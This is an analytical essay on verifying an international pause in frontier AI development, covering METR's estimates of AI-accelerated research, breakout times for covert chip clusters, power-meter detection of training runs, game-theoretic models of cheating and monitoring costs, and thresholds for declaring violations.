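The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates frontier models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

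Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

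Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers move faster. The measured tasks also have clear answers, unlike much research. Still, some real speed-up seems likely. In the companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's reviewers thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

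Another METR report, published on November 20, measured models' "time horizons", meaning how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. It found that these horizons double about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software tasks. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At that rate, an agreement signed six months later would permit models that can handle tasks about three times as long. A covert project would start from those models, so delaying the agreement shortens the breakout time it can offer.

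Estimates for a covert project shouldn't assume Anthropic's full speed-up, because Anthropic uses its own strongest models and has large amounts of computing power to run them and test their ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but some of it may have come from more computing power for experiments, which a hidden project would lack. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but that finding is about a company that can buy more chips.

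Forecasters expect much larger speed-ups at later stages. In AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, AI goes from superhuman coding to superintelligence in about a year. For each milestone along the way, its forecasters estimated how long humans alone would take to reach it from the previous one, then divided by how much AI would speed up research at that point. If humans would need ten years for a step and AI makes research ten times faster, the step takes one year. Some other forecasters have expected about a decade of AI progress in a year, or a century of general technological progress in a few years. METR's twofold speed-up is far smaller than any of these. It could be an early stage of such an acceleration, or part of one that levels off.

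Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends largely on whether better software accelerates research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the total research effort more than doubles the software's efficiency, each doubling of efficiency arrives sooner than the last. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows after an initial burst. This is crucial for a covert project, which can't count on more chips and has to get nearly all its acceleration from software.

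### How much research needs large computing power

A covert project could be slow because testing ideas requires chips, no matter how many ideas AI systems produce. If ideas become abundant, chips may limit progress even more than they do now.

The main evidence against this is a study that the MIRI researcher cites. About two thirds of the recent innovations it covers were developed and tested with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, and about two thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s could perform in about 18 days. A project with only 10,000 hidden chips could run 625 experiments at once, each on 16 chips. The MIRI researcher concluded that chip controls alone would block only around a third of algorithmic innovation, which is why the MIRI treaty also restricts research.

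But counting innovations doesn't measure how much each contributed, and the third that needed more chips might account for most of the gain in capability. Methods also have to be tested at scale, because one that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* tests the hypothesis that the key advances depend on having a lot of compute. It applies such advances to a scaled-down version of the old language model GPT-2 and measures how much training compute each one saves. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

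Another participant thought Plan A does too little about the remaining possibility, which is that someone finds a fundamentally more efficient way of learning that would make AI superhuman on modest hardware. Limits on chips would then offer little protection. Nobody has a good estimate of how likely such a discovery is, and past innovations are poor evidence because they mostly improved the existing approach.

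Both sides are partly right. Hidden clusters are large enough to find many new methods, but probably too small to test and combine them as fast as a leading company can.

### Plan A's estimate of a decade or more

The AI Futures Project's current best guess, as given by Larsen, is that takeoff would be six times slower with a tenth of the computing power for research and development. The 80% confidence interval is 3.5 to 8 times slower.

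The model behind this divides a project's chips among experiments, AI researchers and training runs, then cuts all three by a factor of ten. Progress at first falls by a factor of ten too. It partly recovers, because the project keeps its existing models and better software gets more out of the remaining chips. In the long run, the slowdown N settles at:

N = k^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

Here k is the factor by which research effort falls when computing power falls tenfold, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If they don't get harder (β = 0), the slowdown is k. If they get harder very quickly, the slowdown approaches a factor of ten. For example, k = 2.5 and β = 1.7 give a slowdown of about six. The group's uncertainty about N comes mostly from not knowing how fast software is improving today. The degree to which research effort depends on computing power also matters,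 and the group polled AI researchers about it.

Under Plan A, according to Astral Codex Ten, a country that had hidden 1.5% of its computing power would need "somewhere north of a decade" to get a decisive advantage. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors gave a similar timeline for a hypothetical project with 100,000 hidden chips in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. By 2040, after about ten years, the project might have made its algorithms ten to a hundred times more efficient, but it would still be a few years from fully automating AI research and probably a few more from superintelligence.

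The group's members disagree about the risk from covert projects. The scenario gives a covert project less than a 10% chance of staying undetected and progressing fast enough to win. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the co-authors, puts the risk at around 20%, but that figure includes cases where a project is only on track to overtake the deal and forces the other parties to react. Larsen writes that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they "continue to have substantial uncertainty".

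A decade seems plausible for a small project that has to do its own research. That estimate probably doesn't apply to every agreement, because the group assumed particular limits on chips, leaks and permitted models. It could also become outdated, since Astral Codex Ten expects that models that now need enormous data centers may eventually be trained on a university laboratory's hardware.

### An illustration with a short and a long answer

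The following calculation is only an illustration. It takes the end point to be AI that can do AI research without people, and uses a simple formula:

breakout time = time a leading company would need × slowdown from having fewer chips

Suppose the leading company has 5 million H100-equivalents for research, and the covert project has either 500,000 (a tenth as many) or 50,000 (a hundredth). The company would need either six months or two years to get from the permitted models to the end point. Two years is the upper end of the September 2026 proposal's guess of one to two years. Six months is half the lower end, in case progress is twice as fast as the author assumed. Each tenfold cut in chips makes the work take six times as long, or 3.5 times as long in the case most favorable to the violator.

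| Company's time to the end point | Hidden chips | Slowdown per tenfold cut | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 500,000 | 3.5 | 21 months |
| 6 months | 500,000 | 6 | 3 years |
| 2 years | 500,000 | 6 | 12 years |
| 6 months | 50,000 | 6 | 18 years |
| 2 years | 50,000 | 6 | 72 years |

Hidden computing power affects breakout time the most. Cutting the number of hidden chips from 500,000 to 50,000 multiplies the time by six, while moving the permitted models from six months to two years away multiplies it by four. The uncertainty about chips is also wider than the table shows. Breakout takes about 21 times as long at the bottom of the MIRI researcher's range as at the top.

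The 72-year figure is not realistic, because the chips would wear out long before then. It is also an extrapolation, because the AI Futures Project estimated the effect of one tenfold cut and the figure applies that estimate twice. A project in that row would fail without outside help. A cautious planner would assume 500,000 hidden chips and ignore the lower rows. Breakout could then still take anywhere from 21 months to 16 years, if the slowdown could be as large as a factor of eight and the permitted models as far as two years away. The top of that range is about nine times the bottom, while the September proposal allowed for an error of a factor of three.

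The formula also assumes that the project does all the remaining work itself. If it steals a model that is already at the end point, the breakout time is zero, and the number of chips affects only how many copies it can run. A stolen or leaked training method can also shorten the breakout time. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, quoted by Epoch AI, has said that frontier companies regularly find ways to make training more efficient, often by a factor of about 1.2 and occasionally by a factor of ten. With a tenfold gain, a project with 50,000 chips could train models that used to require 500,000, and inspectors who only counted chips would see no change.

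## How much time is left to detect and answer a violation?

An agreement protects its members only if they can find a violation and respond before the violator reaches the dangerous position:

detection delay + response delay < breakout time

The detection delay is the time from the start of a violation to a finding that other countries accept. The response delay is the time from that finding until their response takes effect. The response window is the breakout time minus the response delay, and the finding has to come within that window. For a country that mainly fears being overtaken, catch-up time replaces breakout time in this calculation.

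In the illustration above, the fastest covert project needed 21 months to break out. If the other countries took a year to agree on a response and carry it out, they would have nine months to find the project.

### How quickly monitors could find a violation

At a data center that inspectors already know about, the first sign of a violation could come within a day. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter outside the operator's control. Training makes power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, while power use from serving customers has no steady rhythm. When the operator didn't try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five-minute recordings, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

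They also tested eight ways of disguising a run. The most effective hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, disguised training needed roughly two to four times as much computing power to reach the same result, so a violator that evaded detection this way would also lengthen its breakout time.

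Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, inspectors who metered 500 honest data centers and treated each day at each site as a separate test would get a false alarm about every two days. A signal from a meter is therefore a reason to send an inspector, but other governments would not accept it as a finding.

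Misuse that shows up only in a company's accounts would take longer to find. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing reports on computing power every two weeks, so a false entry could be two weeks old before an auditor saw it.

Violations are much harder to detect at hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to need less computing power. Satellites can usually spot a site with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents, because it draws some 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants that look odd on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

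Those limits apply to sites that nobody has tried to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. The figure of 10,000 rests on a single study using public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten analyze which sites monitors could find but not how long the search would take, so the detection delay for hidden sites is unknown.

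A violator could also spread its chips out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that data centers with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large training run together. The 500,000 hidden chips in *AI 2040* would fill a hundred such sites, each probably too small for satellites to pick out. But each site would need its own power connection, and the operation would involve many more people, any of whom might reveal the violation. The MIRI treaty would track new chips from the factory, but this can't locate chips that went missing before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that roughly a million chips can't be traced to an owner.

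### How much of the monitoring exists

Little of the technical monitoring is ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features inside chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The chip features, taps and sensors could probably be evaded until engineers make substantial progress on them. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a small and loyal team. The paper limits its analysis to the use of thousands of chips for several months, and a country that already had the right methods could finish a training run in less time.

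In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that countries couldn't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. Scher and Thiergart also expect most methods to need years of research, though one device that they think could be retrofitted to existing chips might take less than two years to design and test. The think tank IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data center, along with hardware on which researchers could test monitoring methods.

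Other methods could start much sooner. Inspectors could visit data centers, count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them in. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human intelligence, which includes spies, whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible and needing less than a year of preparation.

The September 2026 proposal includes a guess that developers are only one to two years from fully self-improving AI. If that is right, an agreement can't wait five years for better technology. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace missing technology, and relying on access seems to be the only practical way to start soon. But governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

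### Why a response takes time even after proof

A country that has found a violation still has to respond to it. Fred Iklé's *After Detection—What?* (1961) argued that arms control experts had concentrated on catching violators and neglected what would happen to them afterwards. Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had examined the problem for RAND in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). A government that expects to be caught may still cheat if it thinks it can discourage the response, get around it or put up with it.

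Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why Iklé expected the response to a violation to be weak. The injured country may have other plans that it doesn't want to endanger over something that has already happened. Economic sanctions are hard to keep up and work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. People around the world soon forget a violation. Military measures can restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, but a violator who risks nothing worse may see little to lose by trying.

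Iklé therefore wanted responses that went beyond restoration and left the violator worse off. The country imposing such responses also has to spend more on defense and accept a more dangerous competition. Its leaders need time to persuade the public to agree to both, and the evidence has to look impartial.

Disputes over evidence have caused delay since then. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It failed to convince many friendly governments, and some concluded that they couldn't trust American evidence. Roberts adds that governments sometimes find it easier to argue about evidence than to join in punishing a violator. Countries that a violation doesn't threaten have even less reason to hurry. Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear program,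 and East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's.

More encouragingly, Roberts points out that many later treaties created permanent bodies to handle compliance disputes, which Iklé hadn't foreseen. Enforcing an AI agreement between the United States and China would also depend less on a coalition, because either country could respond to a violation by restarting its own AI development without asking anyone. Either would need allies mainly for sanctions, such as cutting off the supply of chipmaking machines.

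Restarting research in response to a violation also takes time, which *How to Catch a GPU* leaves out of its analysis. Engineers would have to move chips from serving customers back to research and reassemble teams. If the agreement had required everyone to delete their best models, they would also have to rebuild those. Deletion therefore lengthens both a violator's breakout time and the response delay.

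### How long a rival takes to catch up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this race between violation and response in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). In the model, a leading country and a follower have both paused, and the follower then secretly resumes while the leader stays paused.

The follower advances in two ways. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, written *a*. It also picks up what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion, and this closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, written δ. If the gap at some moment is G, it shrinks at the rate a + δG. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives:

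catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δ × starting gap ÷ a

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u compares the progress from diffusion with the progress from the follower's own research at the start.

Take a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the pause, so the six-month lead equals the gap divided by the follower's speed at that point. Dividing the catch-up time by the lead then gives:

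(1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u = 12 ÷ 6 = 2

This holds when u is about 3.9. Diffusion therefore supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress, or about 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research. Putting u into the first formula gives δ = ln(4.9) ÷ 12, so diffusion closes about 13% of the remaining gap each month.

Catching up takes twice as long as the lead because the follower slows down as there is less left to copy. Suppose the starting gap is 100 units. The follower starts at about 16.6 units a month, of which 13.2 come from diffusion. It would close the gap in six months if it kept up that speed, but at that point 31 units remain. Those take another six months, and by the end the follower is advancing only 3.4 units a month, entirely through its own research.

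The result depends heavily on an untested assumption. With the catch-up time still at 12 months, the share from diffusion is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. With a six-month lead, the formula gives Scher and colleagues' estimate of a six-month catch-up only if there is no diffusion.

### Why the time shrinks during a pause

The simple formula keeps the follower's research speed constant. In the full model, research speeds up as computing power grows and as AI systems help with more of the work. Gan fits the full model to the same six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time and gets slightly different values, with diffusion closing 10.6% of the gap each month and supplying 81% of the follower's initial progress.

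In this model, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries comply, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause therefore begins its own research at twice the speed it would have had on the first day. One that starts after two years begins at four times the first-day speed. Catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 after two, although the leader is just as far ahead. It falls by less than half in the first year because most of the follower's early progress comes from diffusion, which doesn't speed up with computing power.

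A fixed deadline for detection can therefore become useless. Suppose monitors notice a suspicious site five months into a violation, inspectors confirm it two months later, governments argue for two more months, and restarting takes another two. The process takes 11 months. The response comes a month before the follower catches up if the violation began on the first day of the pause, but more than two months too late if it began a year later.

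Countries that are closer together have less time. A follower with more computing power of its own depends less on diffusion, so its progress fades less as the gap closes. Here are Gan's catch-up times in months for followers that all start six months behind:

| Follower | Cheats at the start | Cheats after 1 year | Cheats after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 |
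| Gets 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| Uses only its own research, with half the leader's computing power | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Uses only its own research, with as much computing power as the leader | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

If the two countries are equal in capability, any secret advance puts the violator ahead, so catch-up time is zero. Gan then asks how long a violator needs to build a lead that matters. If such a lead equals the progress a country would normally make in 12 months at full speed, the time needed to build it falls to about seven months after a one-year pause and under four months after a two-year pause.

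The model may understate the time available to detect and answer a violation by a small covert project. Gan assumes that the follower secretly runs its normal research program, with computing power that grows along with the rest of the country's. A project on hidden chips would have much less computing power. With a tenth as much, its own research would run about a third as fast under Gan's assumptions, and the simple formula would give a catch-up time of about 20 months instead of 12. Catching up could take even longer, because this estimate assumes that having fewer chips doesn't slow diffusion, and copying a rival's methods also takes training runs.

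So the falling catch-up times apply best to a violator that diverts declared chips, which monitors can watch most closely. An agreement could also slow the decline in catch-up times by limiting chip production. That would be easier under the MIRI treaty than under Plan A, which deliberately lets computing power grow.

### How much monitoring would deter cheating

Gan then works out how likely detection has to be before cheating stops paying. Each country gets one of four payoffs, in arbitrary units:

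| What happens | Payoff to the country |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival doesn't respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries comply | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while the rival breaks out | 0.6 |

If the rival catches a violator in time, it restarts its own program and both countries race, so the violator gets 1.0. Let q be the chance of being caught in time. Cheating is exactly as good as complying when:

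1.0 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q) = 2.5

This gives q = 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. Any higher chance of timely detection makes compliance the better choice.

In the model, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). Gan's main example has no response delay, so the window is the full 12-month catch-up time. A 32% chance of at least one finding in that window requires a rate of about 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, far longer than the window.

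Monitoring also costs money, and Gan sets the price at 27 units for each finding a month. Each country gains 1.5 by complying together instead of racing, so neither would pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. A government that wanted a 95% chance of catching a violation in time would need ln(20) ÷ 12, or about 0.25:

| Aim | Findings per month | Chance of a finding within 12 months | Chance that a breakout succeeds |
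|---|---|---|---|
| Deter cheating | 0.032 | 32% | 68% |
| Spend the most the parties would accept | 0.056 | 49% | 51% |
| Catch nearly every violation in time | 0.25 | 95% | 5% |

Meeting the 95% standard takes about eight times as much monitoring as deterrence does. That monitoring would cost each country 6.7 units to protect a gain of 1.5 units.

A low rate of findings is enough for deterrence in this example because the violator has a lot to lose by returning to the race. But it deters only a government whose estimates and payoffs match those in the model. If a government cheats anyway, because it misjudges its chances or wants the prize more than outsiders realize, it succeeds about two times in three. Countries that regard a breakout as a catastrophe would hardly accept that. A small increase in the prize would also remove the deterrent. If a successful breakout were worth 4 units instead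 of 3.2, with everything else the same, deterrence would take 0.058 findings a month, just above the rate the parties would agree to.

The response here is Iklé's restorative kind, since it only returns the violator to the race. A harsher response would reduce the monitoring needed. If punishment left a violator with 0 instead of 1.0, the necessary chance of timely detection would fall from 32% to 22%. But Iklé's objection would still apply, because the other country would have to accept the losses that punishing the violator would bring.

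### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

A shorter window needs more frequent findings to give the same 32% chance. As catch-up time falls during the pause, the price of deterrence rises until it uses up everything the countries gain from cooperating:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
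| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so cooperation is barely worthwhile at month 18 and no longer worthwhile at month 24. Monitoring is worthwhile only while catch-up time is at least 6.89 months, and in Gan's example catch-up time reaches that limit at month 18.9. Monitors could still deter cheating after that date, but the countries would rather race than cooperate under the monitoring required.

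The date when cooperation ends depends heavily on the inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules it out from the start. With a response delay of one month, cooperation ends at month 14.8, and with a delay of two months, it ends at month 10.9, so each month that governments spend arguing or restarting shortens the agreement by about four months. If both sides committed to the same safety research, the agreement would last until month 25.5. *AI 2040* has a pause of about five years, which under Gan's assumptions would require much cheaper monitoring or slower growth in computing power.

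Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. With the higher catastrophe risks of the underlying scenario, the leader's threat to restart wouldn't be credible at first. The model calculates only the follower's catch-up time and assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a secret advance by the leader. If that window shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation can end at month 12.4.

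The game also assumes that a country loses its strategic position when it is overtaken. But in Gan's simulation, a leader that waits out a full three-year pause while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first. In that case, a breakout would matter only if the follower could make use of its temporary lead before then.

The model also leaves out false alarms. Real monitors that looked harder would probably produce more false findings as well as more true ones. Even if a false finding occurred only once every 50 months on average, the chance of at least one in the first 18 months would be about 30%. A government that restarted its program in response would end an agreement that nobody had broken.

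## How sure should a country be before it declares a violation?

How sure a country should be before it declares a violation depends on how much harm a false alarm would do compared with a missed violation. It should be at least 80% sure if a false alarm would do four times as much harm, but 20% is enough if a missed violation would. These thresholds apply to declaring a violation and responding to it, since a declaration without a response changes little.

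### The decision threshold

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed violation. A country that acts risks F if the other party has complied, and one that holds back risks M if the party has cheated. Acting is the better choice when the probability of a violation times M is greater than the probability of compliance times F. Rearranged, the rule is to act when:

probability of a violation > F ÷ (F + M)

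The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so doubling both leaves the threshold where it was.

F and M are both differences between two outcomes. F is how much worse off the country is if it responds to an imaginary violation than if it leaves a compliant party alone. M is how much worse off it is if it ignores a real violation than if it responds. M is therefore not the whole harm of the violation. If the response would come too late to help, M is close to zero however terrible the violation is, because the country suffers the harm either way.

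The harm from a false alarm or a missed violation also depends on what the country does in response. Asking for another inspection does little harm if the suspicion is wrong, so F is small and a weak suspicion can justify it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists polygraph tests among 28 possible ways to verify limits on AI research. Scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable, but even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. The calculations below are about the much graver step of abandoning a pause and restarting AI development.

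A standard of proof can imply a threshold for declaring a violation. Baker and colleagues give the example of a verifier who settles for 90% confidence that a party has complied. A country that declared a violation whenever its confidence fell below 90% would be treating a missed violation as nine times as bad as a false alarm.

Technical experts can't decide for a government how to weigh false alarms against missed violations. In the test-ban negotiations of 1963, the American and Soviet governments proposed different numbers of inspections. War on the Rocks describes each number as a political judgment about how much uncertainty that government should accept. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which needed the most intrusive verification.

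### A threshold from Gan's payoffs

Gan doesn't calculate a decision threshold, but the payoffs are enough to work one out. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each country, a race 1.0, and waiting while the rival breaks out 0.6. Suppose that restarting always leads to a race:

- F = 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5
- M = 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4
- threshold = 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 0.4) = 79%

M is small because restarting recovers only part of what the violation takes away. In Gan's example, a country that restarts regains a share of strategic control worth 1.2 on average, but it loses 0.6 to the extra development and 0.2 to a higher risk of catastrophe, so its net gain is 0.4. And a country that loses the contest still keeps everything it values apart from control, unless there is a catastrophe.

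A government that expected a victorious rival to destroy it would value waiting far less. If waiting is worth −10 instead of 0.6, M rises to 11 and the threshold falls to 12%. Two officials could agree on what every satellite photograph shows, both put the probability of a violation at 40%, and still disagree about whether to restart. More inspections might not settle the argument, because the officials disagree about what defeat would mean.

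The assumption that restarting leads to a race also matters. In Gan's model, a country that advances without a response from its rival gets 3.2, compared with 2.5 from cooperation. If the country expected a compliant rival to respond too late, F would be negative (2.5 − 3.2 = −0.7). The country would then gain by restarting even if it were certain that the rival had complied, and its accusation would be a pretext.

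M can also be negative. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, as Gan models it, a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 2.3% for cooperation through a three-year pause. For the first 6.1 months, the leader would therefore rather wait than race, even against a proven violator, so no amount of evidence would justify restarting during that time. After that, enough safety research has accumulated to make a race less dangerous, and M becomes positive.

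### How strong the evidence has to be

The decision threshold is the probability a country has to reach. How much evidence it needs to get there depends on where it starts. Let p be the prior probability, meaning the probability of a violation before the new evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio of the evidence is how much more probable it is if a violation occurred than if it didn't. Multiplying the prior odds, p ÷ (1 − p), by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. The country should act when the new odds exceed F ÷ M, so the evidence is strong enough when:

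likelihood ratio > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (F ÷ M)

No record exists from which anyone could estimate p for an AI agreement. The table shows how much the answer moves with it:

| Prior probability of a violation | Ratio needed with Gan's payoffs (threshold 79%) | Ratio needed if waiting is worth −10 (threshold 12%) | Ratio needed if M is 100 times F (threshold 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 371 | 13.5 | 0.99 |
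| 5% | 71 | 2.6 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 15 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

In the invented uranium plant described earlier, an alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate caught 57% of diversions, so its likelihood ratio was 57. With Gan's payoffs and a 5% prior, that alarm would fall just short of justifying a restart. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate caught 80% of diversions, but its likelihood ratio was only 16, so each alarm was weaker evidence of a diversion.

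The formula can also be used to choose the alarm level. For any shortfall, one can calculate how much more probable it is after a 25 kg diversion than at an honest plant, and set the alarm where that number equals the required ratio. With a 5% prior, this gives:

| Stakes | Shortfall that sets off the alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of missing a 25 kg diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's payoffs | 29.6 kg | 0.2% | 68% |
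| Waiting worth −10 | 16.3 kg | 5% | 19% |
| M is 100 times F | 5.9 kg | 28% | 3% |

A country with those costs, that prior and such poor measurements is right to accept a miss rate of 68%, even though it looks like negligence.

Countries can combine pieces of evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if the errors in each piece are independent. Two independent reports with a ratio of 9 each would have a combined ratio of 81, which is more than the 71 needed in the first table. If both reports came from the same defector, the combined ratio would still be about 9.

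### When the stakes seem unlimited

Some people regard a missed violation as so catastrophic that no false alarm could compare. The last column of the first table shows a mild version of this view, with a 5% prior and M at 100 times F. The required ratio is then 0.19. A ratio below 1 means the evidence points towards compliance, so this country should restart even on evidence that is five times as probable if its rival is complying as if it is violating.

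Suppose inspectors find nothing using a method that catches 80% of violations and has a 1% false-alarm rate. That result has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.20, which lowers the probability of a violation from 5% to slightly more than 1%. But the threshold is 1 ÷ 101, slightly less than 1%, so the country abandons the agreement after a clean inspection.

As M grows without limit, the threshold falls to zero. No inspection can bring the probability of a violation to zero, so the country would restart no matter what the inspectors found. Since the evidence no longer affects the decision, this is an argument against joining the agreement rather than a rule for weighing evidence. A rival that knew a country reasoned this way would also have no reason to comply, since compliance wouldn't protect it from an accusation.

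The argument also ignores the other error. A false alarm could start a race, and a race could end in catastrophe too. If both costs are unlimited, F ÷ (F + M) has no meaning. A better method is to ask how much each error changes the probability of catastrophe. Say that a false alarm adds *f* to that probability, a missed violation adds *m*, and the catastrophe would do harm L. The threshold is then:

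(f × L) ÷ (f × L + m × L) = f ÷ (f + m)

The size of the harm, L, cancels out, so the threshold depends only on how much each error raises the probability of catastrophe. If a false alarm adds 20 percentage points and a missed violation adds 30, the threshold is 40%, whether the catastrophe would kill a million people or everyone. Nobody can do better than guess at those increases.

In Gan's baseline numbers, the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both countries cooperate, 20% if one advances alone and 40% if both race. Restarting in response to a real violation therefore doubles the chance of catastrophe. The only reason to restart is to avoid what the country loses if its rival gains control. Anyone who argues for restarting because the stakes are unlimited has to count the rival's victory as a possible catastrophe and say how likely it is to be one.

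A large but finite M is still a good reason to accept weaker evidence. If M is ten times F, the threshold is 9%, and a country with a 5% prior needs a likelihood ratio of at least 1.9, so the evidence still has to point slightly towards guilt. With the same prior, the country would declare a violation without any evidence once M exceeded 19 times F.

### How false alarms add up

An agreement would involve many checks, and each gives another opportunity for error. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 independent checks is:

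1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

That is the figure if everybody complies. To keep the chance of at least one false alarm across all 100 checks at 5%, the false-alarm rate for each check could be only about 0.05%. At the invented plant, inspectors would then have to set the alarm at a shortfall of 32.8 kg, and they would miss 78% of 25 kg diversions.

It makes more sense to keep the sensitive alarm and treat it as evidence that needs a second look. If one of 100 data centers is violating the agreement, and a check catches 90% of violations with a 1% false-alarm rate, a round of checks produces on average 0.9 true alarms and 0.99 false ones. A given alarm then has a 48% chance of being right, which is above the 12% threshold but well below 79%. If a second, equally accurate check also raised an alarm, the probability would rise to about 99%, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's.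 They would not be independent if the building contained a machine whose power use resembles AI training, because the same detector would raise a false alarm both times.

The problem is worse when violations are rare. Kimpson and colleagues simulated power meters that, over a full day, were at least 870 times as likely to raise an alarm when a disguised training run was under way as when none was. But if only one daily recording in 10,000 contained such a run, about 92% of alarms would still be false.

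Doubt accumulates in the same way when a country tries to confirm that another has complied. The framework of Baker and colleagues requires four claims to be true: that the party has described its declared computing accurately, that this computing follows the rules, that the declared chips do nothing else, and that there are no large hidden clusters. A verifier who was 90% sure of each claim, with independent doubts, would be only 66% sure of all four. To be 90% sure overall, the verifier would have to be about 97% sure of each.

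### The error rates the IAEA chose

The IAEA had to choose such numbers for nuclear inspections. In its standard agreement, it promised "timely detection" of diverted material but didn't define the term. A group of technical advisers spent several years on the problem and in 1977 recommended figures for the significant quantity, the detection time, the detection probability and the false-alarm probability (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The IAEA accepted these as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

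Later glossaries from the agency give these rates for nuclear accounting:

| | 2001 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm probability | Usually 5% or less | Generally small, for example 1% |
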